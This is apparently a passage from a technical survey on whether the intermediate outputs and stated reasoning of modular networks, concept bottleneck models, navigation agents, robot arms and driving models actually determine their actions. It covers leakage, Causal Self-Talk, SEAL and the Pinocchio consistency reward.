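In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the outputs of a modular system's parts explain its result. They studied neural module networks, which answer a question by running a small program of learned modules. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against two images, the program finds the dogs and counts them. It also filters out the dogs that are not black and counts the rest. The sentence is true if the two counts match.

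Developers usually train these networks only on final answers, so nothing forces the "find" module to find every relevant object. In one example, the network correctly answered "false" although its find module had missed a dog. The module had done part of the filtering that a later module was supposed to do. Someone reading the program would have assumed the network had located all the dogs.

Subramanian and colleagues introduced the term module-wise faithfulness for how well each module performs the task it is named for. To measure it, experts drew boxes around the correct objects for every module in 536 examples. A module gets credit for giving a probability above 50% to a box that overlaps sufficiently with a correct one. The F1 score combines the share of the module's boxes that are correct with the share of correct boxes it found. The highest achievable score was 0.89, because the object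 detector did not always propose a suitable box.

| Network | Correct answers | Module-wise faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Limited count module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Limited count module, find and filter trained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Same, with each module's words isolated | 68.7% | 0.47 |

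The flexible count module received image features as well as the probabilities from earlier modules. It could therefore find and filter objects itself, and training put little pressure on the earlier modules to do so correctly. The two simpler count modules did not receive image features, so they could count correctly only if the earlier modules had found the right objects.

Isolating each word from the others prevented a less obvious bypass. A language model's representation of "car" in "red car" may already include that the car is red, so the find module can learn to look only for red cars. One network failed to select any llamas in an image, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating. It found them once the researchers hid the other words.

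The results were similar for networks that answer questions about written passages. Supervising some of the modules lowered a measure of faithfulness error from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. Removing a module that could answer directly from the passage also made the other modules more faithful, but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

This measure scores whether a module's output is correct, not whether the output produced the answer. Suppose an image contains three dogs, the find module misses one, and the count module only adds up probabilities. The network counts two dogs because of the miss, so the find module's wrong output correctly explains the wrong count, even though it lowers the score. A perfect find module would get a perfect score even if the count module didn't use its output. Supervising modules makes their outputs more accurate, and limiting what the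 next module can do makes the answer depend on those outputs.

A navigation developer can use both methods. SemExp's path planner resembles the simple count module, since it receives a goal and an obstacle map but no camera image. MOPA's learned walker has its own depth images, so it could partly choose where to go.

More faithful modules did not always perform better on new kinds of question. In the image tests, the network with the least faithful modules tended to do best on unfamiliar programs. In a test on passages, however, supervising the modules raised the score on unfamiliar questions from 32.3 to 78.3.

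### Extra information in the numbers

Even a strict bottleneck can carry information that a person cannot see. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict concepts people have names for, such as "bone spurs" in an X-ray, and then predict the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. The second stage usually receives each concept as a number between 0 and 1. The exact value can carry information unrelated to the concept, an effect researchers call leakage.

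Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reduced the bottleneck of a network for knee X-rays to a single concept. They trained both stages together and compared the network with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The predictor had an average error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while the network had an error of 0.44 to 0.50. A concept can't be more informative than its true value, so the network must have passed other information through the number meant to represent the concept.

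Training the stages separately does not always prevent this. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a first stage to recognise handwritten fours and fives, then trained a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first stage's two output probabilities. They had removed every four and five from the images, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". That should have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the second stage reached 69%. A seven may look slightly more like a four than a three does, and the probabilities preserve such differences.

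The same thing could happen with a navigation agent's room probabilities. Suppose an agent looking for a mug reaches a doorway to a kitchen. Its display shows only the most likely room, while the component that chooses the action receives the probabilities. Half of these doorways have a chair in the way. If the developer trains this component together with the one that produces the probabilities, training could produce the following code. The numbers are invented.

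| Doorway | Kitchen | Bedroom | Display | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.81 | 0.19 | "Kitchen" | Enter |
| Blocked by a chair | 0.79 | 0.21 | "Kitchen" | Continue along the hallway |

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the exact values add to the plain labels. For this agent, with action $a$, label $c$ and probabilities $\hat c$, it is

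$$I(a;\hat c \mid c) = H(a \mid c) - H(a \mid \hat c, c) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

Here $H$ measures how uncertain the action remains. Someone who knows only the label "kitchen" has a 50% chance of guessing the action, which is one bit of uncertainty. The probabilities encode the missing bit, which is whether a chair blocks the doorway, so someone who also knows them can predict the action every time.

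An ordinary editing test could miss this. The label does not explain why the agent enters one kitchen and passes another, but the test can make it seem to explain the agent's choice. If an experimenter changes the probabilities at a clear doorway to 0.10 for kitchen and 0.90 for bedroom, the label changes and the agent continues along the hallway. A better control would set both doorways to 0.80 for kitchen and 0.20 for bedroom, which keeps the label and removes the hidden difference. If the agent then treats both doorways alike, the decimals had been determining its choice.

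Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If an operator confirms the correct label by setting "kitchen" to 1.00, the agent will try to enter the blocked doorway. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the same problem in an image classifier that tells cats from dogs by tiny differences between the probabilities of "fur" and "tail". Setting "fur" to 1 erases the difference. Stein's planner may have a similar weakness, because its training rewards any estimates that lead to the right choice.

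The simplest remedy is to pass on only the label. The mug-seeking agent would then have no information about the chair, so its developer would have to add a "doorway blocked" output. This remedy is also incomplete, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a lot about an image. Havasi and colleagues instead let the network learn extra, unnamed concepts alongside the named ones. The named concepts then carry less unrelated information, but the extra ones also affect the decision, and people may not be able to interpret them.

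### Whether some leakage is acceptable

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should accept some leakage, because a list of named concepts rarely contains everything a task requires. With only 22 concepts for identifying birds, a network without leakage was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a network with 500 extra unnamed values.

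The second network still responded well to corrections, because Espinosa Zarlenga had also trained it to give the right answer when someone set all the named concepts to their true values. On average, about 4.3 of the five most influential inputs for each bird species were the same as in the network without leakage. Without that extra training, only 2.0 were the same.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, reply that people seldom correct every concept. They prove that a correction can make predictions worse even when a network comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for harmless leakage. The final stage learned to use the unnamed values together with the uncorrected concept, so it may use them wrongly once the concept changes. They substantially reduced the problem by adding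 a training penalty for corrections that increase the error.

A navigation agent with both named and unnamed inputs could therefore respond reliably to corrections after suitable training, but its named outputs would still explain only part of each decision. If it went past a kitchen because of something in the unnamed values, an operator reading the room label would not learn why.

### Messages to an agent without its memory

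Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), trained an agent to act on its own messages by sometimes taking away its memory. The agent moves through a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains a duck with one of four invented names, and the agent has to touch the duck named in its instruction, such as "Collect a gavagai." It can read a duck's name only by entering the room and looking at it. After each attempt, the agent returns to the central room and receives a new instruction. The ducks' names are shuffled 10% of the time and otherwise stay the same, so the agent does best if it remembers which duck is where.

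A small network called a decoder reads the agent's memory and reports where it places each name. By itself, this report is a side output, like the room label in the Layout-aware Dreamer. If the report is fed back to the agent at the next step, it could affect the action, but the agent has little need for it because its memory already contains the same information.

Causal Self-Talk gives the agent a reason. Let $m_t$ be the memory at step $t$, $z_t$ the message and $x_{t+1}$ the next observation. Normally the agent updates its memory by

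$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_t)$$

During training, some updates use the memory from the start of the episode, $m_0$, instead:

$$m'_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_0)$$

In the version that worked best, training proceeds as follows.

1. The agent explores, and the decoder turns its memory into a message about where the names are.
2. The training program compares the message with the true locations and adjusts the decoder.
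3. At each step there is a 3% chance that the program resets the agent's memory to its initial state.
4. The agent receives the message written just before the reset, together with its next observation.
5. It carries on with the task and earns rewards as usual. Since it no longer remembers the ducks, it does better if it uses the message.

Two other versions use recorded trips, so the agent never has to act with a reset memory. One trains the reset agent to choose the actions the original agent would have chosen, and the other trains it to reconstruct the original memory.

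Roy and colleagues tested faithfulness in two ways. First, they compared the unedited message with the room the agent visited next, which measures agreement. Second, they inserted a message at the start of an attempt, giving a random room as the named duck's location, and checked whether the agent went there.

The agent with the ordinary decoder and the agents trained with Causal Self-Talk did about equally well on agreement. The inserted message had no effect on the agent with the ordinary decoder, and only a tiny effect when the decoder's report was fed back without Causal Self-Talk training. All three versions of Causal Self-Talk made the agent much more likely to go where the message indicated. Because agreement stayed similar while the effect of the inserted message grew, this is unusually direct evidence that training can make an agent depend on an output.

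The effect was weaker when the messages were sentences such as "The gavagai is in the red room." Learning from rewards still worked best, imitating the original actions worked moderately well, and reconstructing the memory either disrupted learning or had little effect. The difference may be partly because the sentences described only one duck, while the numerical messages covered all four.

For an inserted message to take effect, the experimenters also had to reset the agent's memory. The test therefore shows that the agent acts on a message when it has no memory of the ducks. On an ordinary trip it has both the message and the memory, and it may rely on the memory. DeepThinkVLA showed a similar difference between cases where only the text supplied the goal and cases where the instruction did too. To find out what a message explains on an ordinary trip, an experimenter would have to insert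 a false message and leave the memory intact.

All the agents earned similarly high rewards, so the method did not noticeably reduce performance on this task. However, the developer needs to know the true locations to train the decoder, and learning from rewards requires extra practice with a reset memory. The message must also contain everything the agent needs after the reset. Four names are easy to report, but a household robot's message might also have to include which doors are closed and which cupboards it has searched. Roy and colleagues suggest resetting the memory to a more recent point, so that the message would have to cover only what had changed since then, but they did not test this.

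### Choosing an action that fits the plan

Developers can also enforce a match between text and action after training. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot arm that writes a plan before it moves. On familiar tasks in one dataset, the plans were always correct, and most failures occurred because the arm didn't follow them, such as when it picked up cream cheese although its plan called for soup.

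Their method, SEAL, has three stages:

1. The model writes the next step of its plan and generates ten possible sequences of movements.
2. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence.
3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the plan. The arm carries out the first sequence that passes.

SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, its success rate was up to 15 percentage points higher than that of the other methods. Its success rate dropped more, to 45%, when Wu and colleagues changed both the camera angle and the background, but this was still more than 17 points above the next best method.

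These results show that checking the outcome makes the arm's behaviour match its plan more often. They don't show that the plan influenced the movements the model proposed. Suppose a model ignores its plan and reaches for the soup 30% of the time and the cream cheese 70% of the time. If the plan says "pick up the soup," the chance that at least one of ten independent proposals goes for the soup is

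$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$$

With a perfect check, the arm would follow its plan in 97% of trials even though the text had no effect on any proposal. The text would still have some influence through the check, because changing "soup" to "cream cheese" would make the check select a different proposal. The plan would then explain why the arm carried out one proposal rather than another, but not why the model generated either of them. An experimenter could separate the plan's effects on generation and selection by giving an edited plan to the model and the original to the check, and then doing the reverse.

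SEAL also depends on good predictions. In these tests it used copies of the simulated environment, so its predictions of what each sequence would do were almost exact. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed virtual copy. GPT-4o sometimes misjudges close contact between the gripper and an object. Checking also can't help if all ten proposals are wrong. An indoor navigator would have the further problem that it can't accurately predict the room beyond an unexplored doorway.

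### Pinocchio's chain condition

Pinocchio, the critic that Foutter and colleagues trained for driving models, scores consistency during training instead of filtering actions afterwards. The driving model writes a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a decision ($z_3$), such as "yield" and "keep to the lane". It then outputs a six-second path ($a$) of 24 points.

Under the chain condition, each stage may depend only on the one before it:

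$$p(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3)$$

The observation $o$ appears only in the first factor, so it can affect the path only through the text. Changing the decision from "keep to the lane" to "turn right" must therefore make the path turn right.

A practical driving model could hardly meet this condition. "Turn right" does not specify where the kerb is, so a planner given only those words cannot place a path accurately in the lane. Foutter and colleagues' model still has access to the images when it generates its path, so the path can still bypass the text. For driving, a more realistic requirement would be for the text to determine the manoeuvre and the images to determine its exact shape.

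Measuring whether the chain holds would require editing the text throughout training, so Foutter and colleagues reward consistency instead. Pinocchio checks five pairs: the image and the scene description, the description and the justification, the justification and the decision, the decision and the path, and the justification and the path. If $R(u,v)$ is 1 when two items are consistent and 0 when they are not, the complete output counts as consistent only if

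$$F = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v) = 1$$

They argue that consistency is necessary. If each stage comes only from the previous one, everything relevant in the path must be traceable through the decision and justification to the scene description, so a perfect judge would find every pair consistent. But consistency is not sufficient, because a model can work out the path directly from the images and write a matching account separately.

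The first half of the argument, that consistency is necessary, holds only if the model uses words with their ordinary meanings. A model could read "turn right" and reliably turn left. Its path would depend entirely on the decision, as the chain requires, but a judge would find the path and the decision inconsistent. ORION's response to its text shows that ordinary usage can't be taken for granted.

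### What the human rating of Alpamayo found

Before building Pinocchio, Foutter and colleagues examined whether training that improves a driving model's path also improves its text. They used 200 recorded scenes to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator read both texts for each scene and judged whether they differed and whether each fitted the image. The researchers separately measured which version's path was closer to the recorded one.

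Sideways accuracy improved most reliably in scenes where the later text was better. But the path also improved in some scenes where neither text fitted the image, and in some where the earlier text was better. When the two versions' texts were similar in quality, forward accuracy improved by similar amounts whether or not the texts fitted the scene. Foutter and colleagues call the link between text and path inconclusive.

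That conclusion is suitably cautious, because some categories contain few of the 200 scenes and the ratings show only whether two improvements tend to occur together. A path can improve because the model has learned to steer better while using the same text in the same way. The later experiments that edited Alpamayo 1.5's text are better evidence of what its path depends on.

### Gains in consistency

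To train Pinocchio, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 examples as consistent or inconsistent. In a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched the majority judgement of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which weights consistent and inconsistent cases equally, was 87%.

They then trained versions of the same driving model with different rewards. The training scenes came from the United States, and the table gives results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany. Lower path error is better.

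| Reward | Path error | Fully consistent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reasoning similar to an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio's version was fully consistent 18 points more often than the version rewarded only for its path, and about 4 points more often than the one rewarded for expert-like reasoning. On scenes in the United States, the gains were 17.4 and 2.4 points. They came mainly from a better match between the text and the path, but the version rewarded for expert-like reasoning described the scenes more accurately.

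Gemini scored these results, and Pinocchio was trained on Gemini's labels, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy Gemini's particular standards. The human ratings make it unlikely that those standards are far from a person's, but the ratings cover only 100 examples from before this training. Having people compare the finished models would be a more independent test.

### Responses to painted hazards

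Foutter and colleagues also had Gemini add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 recorded scenes. They counted how often each model's text and path were appropriate to the hazard, and how often the path was a fitting response to a hazard the model had identified in its text.

| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Text and path aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
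| Trained for an accurate path | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues describe the difference between 7.6% and Alpamayo's 4.6% as a 1.6-fold improvement in responsiveness. Out of 66 scenes, these percentages correspond to five scenes and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The other columns give a reason to doubt that the text guided the path. The Pinocchio model's path responded in 21 scenes and its text in 12, so the path responded without the text in at least nine scenes. If text and path had responded independently, both would have done so in about four scenes ($66 \times 0.182 \times 0.318 \approx 3.8$), close to the five that Gemini counted as aligned. This comparison is rough because Gemini may have applied a stricter standard to alignment than to the separate responses, but the result is still what one would expect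 if the hazard often influenced the path directly through the images.

### Better-looking text without more influence

Rewarding a driving model for consistency between its text and its path may make the path follow the text, or it may make the text better at predicting the path the model would have chosen anyway. Suppose a model always moves left around a parked van but writes "move left" only 60% of the time. Training could raise that to 95% without changing the path. The consistency score would rise, but replacing "left" with "right" in the text would affect the path no more than before.

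The results give some evidence that consistency can rise for such reasons. Rewarding only an accurate path raised the share of fully consistent outputs from 27.7% to 43.4%, although the reward didn't depend on the text. If the text often describes the correct manoeuvre, a model that drives more accurately will match its text more often, even if it doesn't use the text.

A consistency reward might also favour vague text. "Proceed with care" is compatible with more paths than "brake for the cyclist," so it is less likely to contradict the agent's path. Pinocchio limits this vagueness in decisions by having the model choose a specific manoeuvre, such as a turn or a lane change, from a fixed list. The justification is not restricted to a list, and Foutter and colleagues do not report whether it became less specific.

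Rewarding consistency may also make an agent's text actually influence its actions. Alpamayo 1.5, whose training included such a reward, does respond to the meaning of its text, though its newer language model may be the reason.

Foutter and colleagues also tried a reward based on swapping in other reasoning, which comes closer to directly rewarding the reasoning's influence on the path. It produced accurate paths, with an error of 4.20, but only 43.9% of outputs were fully consistent. The reward may still have made the paths depend more on the text, since that can happen without the text becoming more consistent.

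Editing the text of models trained with and without Pinocchio's score, using the same scenes and a paraphrase as the baseline, would settle whether the reward makes the text affect the driving more. It does if the content effect is larger in the model trained with the score and that model's paths move in the direction the new text describes. If only the consistency score differs, the model has learned to describe its driving better, and correcting its text would not change where the car goes.
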